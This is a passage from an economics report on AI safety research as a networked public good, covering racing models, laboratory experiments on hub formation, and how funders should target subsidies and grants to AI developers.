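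Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about safety research. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. Both firms race if the risk is low, restraint is the only equilibrium if it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster progress on safety makes restraint possible in more cases and racing in fewer, but never rules racing out completely.

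This result differs from Gan's because the firms in the two models have different options. Gan's developers choose one speed for the whole period. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm can hold back on the understanding that its rival will too. The more optimistic result therefore depends on each firm being able to see how advanced its rival is. When capabilities stay hidden until release, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

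*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. In that model, slow detection can even produce an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. Both firms also race until disaster strikes if each thinks it fairly likely that its rival won't stop under any circumstances. Shared evaluations might help if the results let companies check each other's progress, a benefit the public-goods model leaves out.

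### When a safety warning helps a competitor

The same information can also speed up a race. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help others fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to show that a warning about a danger is also news of technical progress. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving security specialists access to its models, but public records don't show whether the announcement changed its plans. There is clearer evidence that OpenAI responds to news about rivals in its statement that it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours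 of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a developer that finds a dangerous capability can warn the public or keep quiet. A warning lets others prepare, which reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt both the developer and its rival. But the warning may also convince the rival that it is falling behind and should speed up. A developer with a valuable lead would lose the most if that happened, so it reports fewer of its dangerous findings. The model includes both parts of β, because a developer weighs the shared risk of an accident against the rival's response.

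Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if that lower risk is a developer's only reward for warning. The developer shares in the harm from an accident, so it would accept the burden of warning only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards, such as publicity or payments for reporting, remove this guarantee.

The table shows Ding's numerical example. In the last column, the developer can also report privately to the people who would fix the problem.

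| | Lower reward | Higher reward | Lower reward with a private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings reported by a developer with a lead | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Dangerous findings reported by other developers | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

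The higher reward produces many more warnings but makes an accident more likely, because the rival now speeds up after every warning. The private channel gets nearly as many reports from developers with a lead, and the rival rarely responds. These numbers come from assumed costs and payoffs, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

A hub that fears its rivals' response might therefore send a dangerous finding to the people who can fix the problem but not to its rivals. That would protect the public from that danger, but it would not give other developers a test they could run on their own models.

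## Checking the predictions against laboratory experiments

All these models assume that developers work out their best replies and act on them. To check whether people do this, economists have paid students according to Galeotti and Goyal's formula and let them choose how much to produce and whom to link to. The students produce abstract units instead of research, but they can become hubs or adopters as developers can.

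Chen, Lane and McDonald (2025), in *Endogenous network formation in local public goods*, tested the case in which players differ in what a unit costs them or how much they value it. Chen (2023) registered the trial under the same title, with a planned sample of 304 students at two universities and 24 to 32 students in each of 12 treatments. Participants could get units by producing them or by paying for links to others. They formed core-periphery networks, as Kinateder and Merlino (2017) predict, but they often produced more and formed more links than predicted, which sometimes reduced efficiency. Their choices moved somewhat closer to the equilibrium as they repeated the game.

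Chen registered the trial about 19 months after the last session, so the registration can't show that the predictions came before the data. Chen and colleagues think the core forms because different people sort themselves into different roles. Chen (2023) registered a follow-up with identical participants, *Endogenous Network Formation in Local Public Goods with Homogenous Agents*, which would help test this.

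### How many people did the work

Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, had 152 people play 24 rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. A person working alone would want 12 units, which cost 60 points. Two linked people could use each other's units. For about two minutes, everyone could change their production and links at any time. Payment depended only on the production and links in place at a random moment near the end.

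A link cost 10, 24 or 36 points, so k, the link cost as a share of the cost of the stand-alone level, was 0.17, 0.4 or 0.6. The theory allows up to four hubs at the lowest link cost, two at the middle cost and one at the highest. The table gives averages for players with equal production costs. A player counts as a hub in the table if all three others paid for a link to them.

| | k = 0.17 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 |
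|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total production | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Actual total production | 15.2 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Units each person could use | 12.7 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Links per group | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Hubs per group | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Production by a hub | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Production by anyone else | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Points per group | 659 | 623 | 612 |
| Points per group in the worst equilibrium | 696 | 636 | 648 |

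People clearly shared, since groups produced fewer than the 48 units that four people working alone would have produced. The median person had access to exactly 12 units, as the theory predicts. But few groups split into one person who produced everything and three who produced nothing. About a quarter of the groups formed a network with a predicted shape, and hardly any also produced the predicted amounts. Groups still earned more than the 576 points they would have earned without links.

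Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2014), in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, found even less specialization in their basic version. Participants stayed in the same group of four or eight for 75 periods and chose simultaneously. Links worked in only one direction, like the use of a published test, and k was 0.64. Even in the last 25 periods, a single hub supplied everyone only about 10 percent of the time. Participants averaged 33 points per period in groups of four and 39 in groups of eight, but would have earned 42 by working alone.

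The likely reason is that groups failed to coordinate. With one hub, the hub earns 42 points and each adopter earns 82, so everyone would prefer someone else to be the hub. Usually two or three people in a group each produced the full stand-alone level. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, groups in earlier experiments also rarely settled on a star when its positions had unequal earnings, but did so more often when players differed in ways that narrowed the gap in earnings.

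Adjusting continuously may also help people coordinate. In *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan ran three games of this kind, including a public-goods game, with groups of 8 to 100 people, and found that the networks were almost always highly efficient. But the groups of four in the table could also adjust continuously, and they did worse than the worst equilibrium.

### Whether larger groups rely on fewer people

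Galeotti and Goyal predict that the share of people who produce anything shrinks as the group grows. *Network Formation in Large Groups* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2019) tested this on 1,096 people in groups of 4, 8, 50 and 100. The stand-alone level was nine units and k was 0.96. Each person could also use half of what people two links away produced, so a connector who produced nothing could still be useful.

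The experimenters measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group has everything. For production, it rose from 0.48 in groups of four to 0.75 in groups of 50 and 100. For links received, it rose from 0.61 to 0.89.

Part of this increase occurs because the coefficient's maximum rises with group size. If one person does everything, the coefficient is 0.75 in a group of four and 0.99 in a group of 100. As a share of the maximum, the coefficient for production rose from 64 percent in the smallest groups to 76 percent in the largest, a much smaller increase.

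The total was also far higher than the theory predicts. In groups of 50 and 100, the two most connected people produced about 15 and 13 units, and everyone else averaged 3.2. At these rates, a group of 50 would produce about 183 units instead of the predicted nine, and the two most connected people would supply only 15 percent of the total. In this experiment, the law of the few describes who received links much better than who did the work.

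Each version of the experiment had only three or four groups of each size, so the exact figures are uncertain. The smaller groups are more relevant to AI because fewer than ten developers do most of the published safety research.

### Whether links go to the people who produce most

This prediction held fairly well. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who produced more received more links, with a correlation of about 0.42 when everyone had the same costs.

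They also tested the claim that a slight cost advantage determines who becomes the hub. One randomly chosen person in each group paid 3 points per unit while the others paid 5. The theory predicts that this person will always be the only hub. The low-cost producer was the hub in 116 (57 percent) of the 203 cases in which someone had links from all three others, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. But most low-cost producers did not become such hubs, and having a low-cost producer in the group did not reduce the number of links.

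In the large groups, the most connected people produced a great deal when participants saw only their own earnings. When participants could see everyone's earnings, the number of links a person had was only weakly related to how much they produced, and in some groups the most connected person produced nothing.

### Why people produced too much

Goyal and colleagues explain the surplus in their groups with the same chain reaction that makes a working centre unstable in a fixed star. The hub contributes less and relies on what its adopters add, until one of them prefers to drop the link.

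For a single hub, they calculate that this leaves the hub with 7.2 units and each adopter with 4.8 when k is 0.4 or 0.6, which is close to the actual figures in the table. When k is 0.17, they calculate 10 units for the hub and 2 for each adopter. The actual figures, 6.0 and 3.3, are far from these, perhaps because groups often had more than one popular producer.

Cutting back also changed who benefited. At k = 0.6, a hub should earn 144 points and an adopter 168, but hubs earned 167 on average and the others 151. This reversal can happen only if links work in both directions, so it doesn't apply to published tests.

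Confusion explains more of the surplus in large groups. In groups of 50 and 100, the most connected person typically earned 59 points and the second most connected 47, although either could have earned 81 by working alone. When Choi and colleagues showed participants everyone's earnings, these two people cut their production by 61 and 68 percent, and the most connected person's earnings roughly tripled. They had apparently not realised how much the competition for links was reducing their earnings.

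Showing earnings made little difference to production in groups of four and eight. Participants in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues could see everyone's earnings throughout and still produced too much. Confusion about earnings is therefore unlikely to explain surplus work in a small industry.

### How the linking cost changed behaviour

Higher linking costs had most of the predicted effects. As the linking cost k rose from 0.17 to 0.6, groups formed fewer links, had fewer hubs and earned less, while the amount each person could use hardly changed. However, total production rose by 28 percent, although the model predicted that it would stay the same.

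Cheaper links reduced total production by 22 percent and raised group earnings by about 8 percent. If AI developers responded the same way, better access to each other's research would reduce the total produced without reducing what each can use.

None of these experiments included a second good, so they can't test Allmis and Merlino's predictions about specialization by topic or the harm from making links slightly easier to form.

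### When adopters bring status

A developer whose tests become popular may find it easier to hire researchers or gain influence with governments. Van Leeuwen and colleagues represented such benefits by paying each person for every link that others formed to them. The table shows the results with no payment, 22 points per link and 66 points per link. Earnings exclude these payments. The best amount for a hub to produce was always four units.

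| Payment per link | Group size | Periods with one hub for everyone, last 25 | Production by that hub, all periods | Points per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9% | 1.8 | 33 |
| 0 | 8 | 11% | 1.8 | 39 |
| 22 | 4 | 86% | 2.2 | 61 |
| 22 | 8 | 73% | 3.5 | 82 |
| 66 | 4 | 53% | 3.6 | 60 |
| 66 | 8 | 86% | 7.1 | 68 |

The payment makes people want to be the hub, and they become the hub by producing more than the current one. In the first 25 periods, several people often competed by producing large amounts. Eventually all but one gave up, and the remaining hub kept producing enough to discourage challengers. The published version, *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (2020), calls the condition that predicts these outcomes challenge-freeness. *Superstars need Social Benefits*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, describes an earlier experiment with separate participants, which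 also found that benefits from incoming links helped groups reach an equilibrium.

A fairly small payment is enough to make the hub's position attractive. In the basic model, with the cost of the stand-alone level equal to 1, a hub pays 1 and an adopter pays k. The hub does better if

status reward per adopter > (1 − k) / number of adopters

With k = 0.3 and nine adopters, the reward has to be above 0.078. If a stand-alone programme takes 100 staff-months, each adopter must bring the hub a benefit worth about eight staff-months.

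Strong competition for status can also waste effort. In groups of eight with the highest payment, hubs produced about seven units. Each unit after the fourth cost 55 points but was worth at most 24 to the whole group. AI developers competing for reputation might similarly publish tests that attract attention but add little to those already available.

Most of the hubs' extra production came from competition rather than fairness to the people who linked to them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this by giving new participants the same networks and payments without letting them choose their links. Hubs then produced 2.0 units in groups of four and 2.9 in groups of eight, compared with 3.6 and 7.1 when they had to compete. Fairness may account for the small excess in groups of eight.

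### How AI developers differ from the participants

The experimenters set the value of each unit and the cost of each link, so their results show how people respond to the model's payoffs, but not whether AI developers have such payoffs. Participants also didn't compete for customers, so a hub lost none by helping an adopter. Participants couldn't refuse to share, and another person's unit always fully replaced one of their own. Their choices couldn't harm anyone outside the group.

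Mistakes also cost participants little money. They earned about €14 on average in the experiment with groups of four and €31 in the one with status payments. A company with far more at stake can pay people to calculate its best reply, which should make confusion less common. But it usually has less information than the participants did, because it sees only the safety research that its competitors publish.

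Companies also change their plans much more slowly than the students in these experiments, who can stop being a hub in seconds. A company needs months or years to hire a research team, which could make failed coordination last longer. But a large team is a visible commitment, so once one company has built it, the others may have little doubt about who will do the work.

### How repeated play could sustain more research

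Large AI developers deal with each other for years, so each can make its research next year depend on what the others do this year. In the one-shot model, the two linked developers with a logarithmic benefit do one unit of research between them, but they would be better off with two.

Suppose each agrees to do one unit a year, for a payoff of −0.31. A developer that breaks the agreement and does nothing can still use the other's unit, so its payoff that year is 0. From the next year on, they go back to half a unit each, with a payoff of −0.5. If δ is the weight a developer puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's, it keeps the agreement when

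−0.31 / (1 − δ) ≥ −0.5·δ / (1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least about 0.61. If the other developer needs two years to notice that the research has stopped, the minimum rises to about 0.78. Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder, even between developers that expect to deal with each other for a long time.

A harsher response to a broken agreement makes cooperation easier to sustain. The one-shot model also has an equilibrium in which one developer does all the work, for a payoff of −1. If both developers expect that whoever breaks the agreement will have to do all the work from then on, a δ of about 0.31 is enough to sustain cooperation. With several equilibria, cooperation can also survive for a while in a game with a known end, because the players can still threaten to move to a worse equilibrium.

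The 75-period experiment gave people a good opportunity to cooperate in this way. Without status payments, members of a group of four could have taken turns as a hub that produced four units. Each would have averaged 88.5 points per period, more than twice what they could earn alone. No group did this. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that such cooperation is rare in experiments with more than two players, unless the players have another way to encourage it, such as punishing or excluding those who don't contribute.

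Participants in these experiments were not allowed to talk, but AI developers can negotiate, sign agreements and stop sharing with a company that contributes nothing. In the 2025 joint test, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent staff time testing the other's models, which looks more like an exchange of favours than free riding. Repeated play is thus another possible reason why several developers do safety research at once, along with partial substitution and the private benefits of doing the work.

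When one developer cuts the research it shares, the one-shot model predicts that the others will do more to make up for the loss. If developers instead cooperate only as long as everyone contributes, the others should share less too. In 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly made publication harder. Anthropic published more safety papers that year than the year before and OpenAI published fewer, so the evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

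## Choosing whom to subsidise

A funder that pays one developer for safety research also changes what the others do, because each of them responds to the research it can use. Sometimes these responses make the total amount of research the same whichever developer receives the money.

### When the recipient makes no difference

Moving income between people who all contribute to a public good leaves the total amount of the good unchanged, a result economists call neutrality. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that it holds however people's preferences differ. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, developed a fuller theory of it.

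When contributors have limited budgets, moving money from one to another can leave total research unchanged. Suppose two linked developers, A and B, each have a budget of 3 to divide between research and everything else, and each one's payoff is the logarithm of its other spending plus the logarithm of their total research. Each then does best when its other spending equals their total research, so each spends 1 on research and 2 on everything else. If 0.5 of A's budget moves to B, A spends 0.5 on research and B spends 1.5. Total research is still 2, and each still spends 2 on everything else.

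In Warr's proof, each contributor's other spending depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets gives one equation in total income and the total amount of the good, and the distribution of income does not appear in it.

A foundation brings in outside money, which raises total research, but by less than the foundation spends. In the example, total research is always a third of all the money available, so a grant of 0.5 raises it from 2 units to about 2.17. The developers' other spending rises by the remaining two-thirds of the grant. The result is the same whether A or B receives the grant or the foundation does the research itself.

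Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that neutrality fails unless everyone affected already contributes and nobody loses more than they were contributing. If 1.5 of A's budget moved to B, A would stop its research and B would do 2.25 units, so the total would rise. Warr also warned that the proof does not extend directly to two or more public goods, so the theorem does not cover developers that do both evaluations and interpretability.

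Experiments give the idea partial support. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, moving income between group members did not change the group's total contribution, although individuals adjusted less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni taxed participants to pay for a public good, and their voluntary contributions fell by less than the tax. Andreoni attributes this to a private benefit that people get from contributing. A developer that does research partly to attract staff has a similar reason not to cut back fully.

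### How a network changes the result

In Warr's model, every contributor benefits from every other's contributions. Allouch (2015), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, studied the case where people benefit only from their neighbours' contributions. Small transfers within a group of contributors are then always neutral only if all members have the same neighbours, counting each member as their own neighbour. Keeping only total contributions unchanged requires a weaker condition, but every contributor must still be linked to every other. Both results assume that people respond to their neighbours weakly enough that there is only one equilibrium.

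Suppose three developers are in a row, A–B–C, with the same preferences as before and budgets of 3, 4 and 3. A funder has 0.2 to give away.

| Recipient | Research by A, B and C | Total research | Research A, B and C can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2, 3, 2 |
| A | 1.15, 0.9, 1.05 | 3.1 | 2.05, 3.1, 1.95 |
| B | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9 | 3 | 2.1, 3, 2.1 |

A grant to A increases total research, but B responds by cutting its own, which leaves C with less to use than before. A grant to B adds nothing to the total, but it gives A and C more research to use. If all three developers were linked to each other, the total would rise from 2.5 units to 2.55 whoever received the grant.

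The hubs in Galeotti and Goyal's model meet Allouch's condition because they are all linked to one another and every adopter links to all of them. A funder choosing between two such hubs probably need not spend long deciding. Two unlinked specialists, such as A and F in the six-developer example, do not meet the condition.

### Why the form of the grant matters

In the payoff formula for developers, research has a constant unit cost and there is no fixed budget, so grants displace even more of a developer's own spending. A hub that wants one unit of research and receives a grant for 0.3 units pays for only the other 0.7 itself. A grant adds research only if it pays for more than the hub would have done alone, and an unrestricted cash gift never adds any.

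A matching grant avoids this by lowering the price of further research. If the funder pays a share v of the cost of every unit, a hub with the logarithmic benefit does

1 / (1 − v)

units. At v = 0.2 that is 1.25 units, of which the hub pays for 1 and the funder for 0.25. The hub spends as much of its own money as before, so the whole grant is additional. If the value of research fell off faster than the logarithm assumes, the hub would save some of its own money, and part of the grant would be lost.

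Faias and colleagues report a similar result from later work on Warr's setting. When everyone contributes, a small matching grant can always leave everybody better off.

### A rule for networks that do not change

*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) shows how a planner should divide a budget when the links are fixed. It splits any set of changes in players' incentives into patterns that the players' responses enlarge or shrink without altering their proportions, and calculates by how much. When efforts are substitutes, the responses most enlarge the pattern in which neighbours' incentives move in opposite directions.

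Two linked developers have only two such patterns. Either both change by the same amount, or one rises by as much as the other falls. In Galeotti and colleagues' version of a local public good with full substitution, the developers' responses to each other shrink the shared change to two-thirds of its size and double the opposite one. Differences between neighbours therefore lead to larger differences in how much each of them works.

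Suppose two connected developers, A and B, would each want 2 units of research if it were free. A starts with none, and B starts with 0.4 units that A can't use. In equilibrium, A does 0.8 units and B does 0.4. If a funder gives A a little finished research, the developers' total payoff rises by 0.8 for each unit given. The same gift to B doesn't raise the total at first, because B cuts its own work, A does more to make up for it, and A's loss cancels B's gain. When one of two connected developers is doing most of the work, the funder should help that one.

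With a large enough budget, the planner can give every player all the research it wants, so that nobody has to do any. Galeotti and colleagues assume that the cost of an intervention rises with the square of its size, which favours spreading money across many players. They also assume that spillovers are weak enough that only one equilibrium exists, so the rule does not cover networks of hubs and adopters, where the same links can support very different outcomes.

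### Two specialists or one generalist

When developers choose their own links, a grant can also change who links to whom. Kinateder and Merlino show that in a fixed core-periphery network, the planner should give income to the core. If players can form new links in response, the planner should instead give it to those who value the public good highly but are not central because they lack resources. In their model with only one public good, the planner's transfers always lead to a star around a single hub.

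Allmis and Merlino find that, with two goods, whom the planner should subsidise depends on the budget. The planner pays part of the cost of each unit, as in a matching grant. A small budget should go to players that others already link to, since it is too small to make anyone else worth linking to. A large budget should go to a player with a middling taste, who then becomes the only hub. With a medium budget, the planner may create a new hub while some of the old ones remain. They compare this to giving small grants to productive specialists and large ones to "the average scientist", even one who was not especially productive before.

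The switch appears in the earlier example of six developers with tastes of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a linking cost of 0.5, A does one unit of evaluations, F does one unit of interpretability, the other four link to both, and the total payoff is −6. Splitting a budget of 0.1 between A and F raises each one's output to 1.05 units. Each of the six developers gains ln(1.05), or about 0.05, and the total rises to −5.71. The split hardly matters, since giving all 0.1 to A has almost the same effect.

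If D, whose taste is 0.5, gets the 0.1 subsidy and becomes the only hub, it does just 0.55 units of each kind. Four of the other five developers then have to choose between topping this up and accepting less. The total is about −6.69.

At a budget of 1, the order reverses by a small margin. A and F would do 1.5 units each, for a total of −3.57, while D would do one unit of each kind, for a total of −3.50. The adopters can use less research when D is the hub, but only five links are needed instead of eight. D becomes the better choice at a budget of about 0.93, which is nearly the cost of its whole stand-alone programme.

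These totals leave out the funder's own money and assume that the developers settle on the equilibrium the funder intends, which they may not do. If a funder offers D the 0.1 while A and F are still working, D keeps using their research and never draws the money, so the total stays at −6. D would rather do the research than pay for two links only if the budget were above 1.

A grant to the specialists can fail in the same way. In the equilibrium where B and E are the hubs, A and F draw only about 0.03 when offered the rate meant to pay out 0.1. B and E remain the hubs, and the total rises from −6.87 to −6.84. Allmis and Merlino avoid this problem by assuming that players always reach the best equilibrium. A real funder would have to find out which developers the others rely on now.

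Third parties might prefer D even at a somewhat smaller budget, because F, which never links to A, would get evaluations from D along with the interpretability research it wants.

With a budget of 5, D would do three units of each kind. After subtracting the 5, the total payoff is −1.91, almost exactly the best the six developers could achieve together. The other five developers could fund the budget themselves through a levy of 1 each. After paying it, each would have a payoff of about −0.4 instead of −1, and D would gain too. This resembles the personalised taxes and subsidies that Elliott and Golub use to describe efficient agreements, except that all five pay the same amount here. The developers would still need a way to enforce the levy, because each would do better if the other four financed D.

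### Partial substitution and rivalry

The comparison changes if borrowed research replaces only a share θ of a developer's own, or if each developer has a net stake β in its rivals' safety. The table shows the choice in each case, and its last column gives the budget above which D becomes the better recipient.

| Case | No subsidy | 0.1 to A and F | 1 to A and F | 1 to D | Budget at which D is better |
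|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, β = 0 | −6.00 | −5.71 | −3.57 | −3.50 | 0.93 |
| θ = 0.9 | −6.42 | −6.13 | −3.99 | −4.02 | 1.03 |
| θ = 0.6 | −7.82 | −7.57 | −5.61 | −5.77 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.1 | −4.76 | −4.39 | −1.62 | −1.99 | 1.4 |
| β = −0.1 | −5.92 | −5.75 | −4.81 | −4.04 | 0.4 |

Rows with a different β are not comparable with the others, because the payoffs then include each developer's stake in its rivals.

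A substitution rate of θ = 0.9 is enough to reverse the choice at a budget of 1. A producer can use its own research in full, while every other developer loses a tenth of it. Two developers avoid that loss when A and F are the hubs, but only one does when D is the hub. The gap widens at θ = 0.6.

If β is positive, each gain in safety also benefits five rivals, so the amount of research matters more relative to linking costs. That favours A and F, who together produce more. If β is −0.1, the rivals' losses cancel half of every gain, so saving on links matters more, and D becomes the better choice at less than half the original budget.

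The negative case gives a funder good reason to be careful about whose payoff it counts. At β = −0.1, backing A and F with a budget of 1 gives each adopter about 1.3 units of each kind of research, while backing D would give less than 0.8 of each. The developers prefer D because they lose customers when their rivals become safer. A charity trying to protect the public has no reason to share that preference and would probably choose A and F.

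### Paying for research, links or an independent hub

A funder could also pay for links, or give the whole budget to an organisation that has no AI model of its own. The next table compares these options for a budget of 1, again with θ = 1 and β = 0. In the last column, no developer shares anything unless a grant requires it.

| Use of the money | Total payoff if A and F share | Total payoff if nobody shares |
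|---|---|---|
| No grant | −6.00 | −8.38 |
| Matching grants to A and F | −3.57 | −7.57 |
| Matching grants to A and F that require publication | −3.57 | −3.57, less the cost to them of publishing |
| Part of the cost of every link | −5.00 | −8.38 |
| An independent hub that does one unit of evaluations | −5.50 | −6.66 |

Paying for links that developers would have formed anyway only transfers money from the funder to the adopters, and nobody does or uses more research. A small subsidy can even do harm, as in the earlier example with D.

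Link payments are more useful for a company that cares little about safety research. In the earlier example, one company values the research a tenth as much as the others do, so it would not pay 0.5 for a link worth 0.33 to it. If a funder pays the missing 0.17, the company can use one unit of research instead of 0.1. Of the grants considered here, this is the cheapest way to increase the research a developer can use. The developers' total payoff hardly changes, so the benefit goes almost entirely to people an unsafe model could harm.

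A funder can also lower the linking cost for everyone, for example by paying a hub's engineers to document a test suite properly. If that cut the cost of a link from 0.5 to 0.4, the eight links in the example would save 0.8 in total. Unlike a transfer, this removes work that would otherwise be repeated for each link.

An independent hub mostly replaces A when A already shares its evaluations. A stops working and links to the hub, so the funder spends 1 and the developers gain only 0.5. When nobody shares, the same money gains them about 1.73. However, the funder has to pay for every unit the hub produces, whereas a developer with a matching grant still pays for the amount of work it would have done alone.

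**Requiring recipients to publish.** If A and F keep their work secret, a publication requirement raises the value of a matching grant far more than extra money would. They will accept the requirement only if they gain more from the grant than they lose by publishing. With a budget of 1, each gains about 0.41 from the subsidy and would accept any smaller loss from publishing. With a budget of 0.1, each gains only 0.05. If a stand-alone programme takes 100 staff-months, that gain would cover five staff-months of writing, cleaning up code and answering questions, but no loss of competitive advantage as well. A small grant therefore can't persuade a company with a reason for secrecy to share much of its work.

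### Evidence from firms that compete

König, Liu and Zenou (2019) made estimates of this kind for commercial research in *R&D Networks*, but there are none for AI safety research. In their model, a firm's research lowers its own production costs and those of its partners, while firms in the same market take business from each other. They estimated both effects from company reports and records of research collaborations. To separate causation from correlation, they used tax changes, as Bloom and colleagues did, and also replaced the actual collaborations with ones predicted from the firms' existing characteristics.

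They then calculated which subsidies would most increase welfare, meaning the combined benefit to firms and consumers. Paying every firm the same amount per unit of research would raise welfare by up to 4 percent, while setting a separate rate for each firm would raise it by up to 80 percent. The firms that should receive the most were not always those with the largest market share, the most patents or the most central position, because the best subsidy depends on both how much business a firm takes from others and how much its partners learn from it. Market share mainly reflects the first, while patents and network position mainly reflect the second.

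The 80 percent figure does not apply to safety research. In König and colleagues' model, consumers gain from cheaper products, and a firm does more research when its partners do more, so a subsidy to one firm encourages the others, whereas in the public-goods model it discourages them. König and colleagues also hold the network fixed and give their planner a separate estimate for every firm, and no funder has such estimates for AI developers. The warning against ranking candidates by size, output or centrality alone probably does apply to safety research.

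### What existing programmes pay for

Current funding goes mostly to researchers outside the large developers, so it is closer to paying for independent hubs than to the matching grants in Allmis and Merlino's model. The UK AI Security Institute, which also writes tests, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, for grants of up to £1 million each. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

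In both cases, AI companies help pay for research that their competitors can use, which is a small version of the levy in the six-developer example. *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a newer and much larger arrangement. Britain's plan of October 2026 includes a biosecurity lab to which OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in resources. These could include computing power or access to models as well as cash, so the figure may overstate what the lab can spend.

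The size of a programme is a poor guide to its effect on developers. A grant for a paper on alignment theory may change nothing at any company for years, while a much smaller grant could produce a well-documented test that companies use within a month. The terms of the grant also matter. A recipient required only to publish a paper does not have to release working code, and a licence that forbids commercial use could exclude the companies the funder wants to reach.

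### Checks before making a grant

A funder can test most of the assumptions behind these results by asking a few companies direct questions.

1. What would the applicant do next year without the grant? The funder should ask for a staffing plan written before the application, and match spending instead of paying for a fixed project. If there is no such plan, it is safer to assume that much of the money will replace the applicant's own.
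2. Who used the applicant's research last year? A list of named users is better evidence than citations, and a call to two or three of them will show how much work the research saved. If nobody used it, the money may be better spent on documentation or on help for adopters.
3. What would other producers stop doing? If a developer says it would drop its own tests once the applicant's were available, the funder should find out who relies on those tests now.
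4. Is the budget large enough to create a new hub? For a generalist whose own programme would take 100 staff-months, the basic example requires funding worth about 93. If only 60 percent of the research transfers, it requires about 140. A funder with less should normally support research that others already use.
5. What exactly will the applicant release, when, and under what licence? Paying part of the grant on release gives the developer a reason to finish the job. The funder should also ask what publishing will cost, because a developer that loses more by publishing than it gains from the grant will turn the money down or release as little as it can.
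6. How will the funder know whether the grant worked? The number of papers can rise while some developers have less research to use, as happened to C in the row of three. A year later, the funder should ask each developer which outside tests it ran on its latest model and which of its own it gave up.
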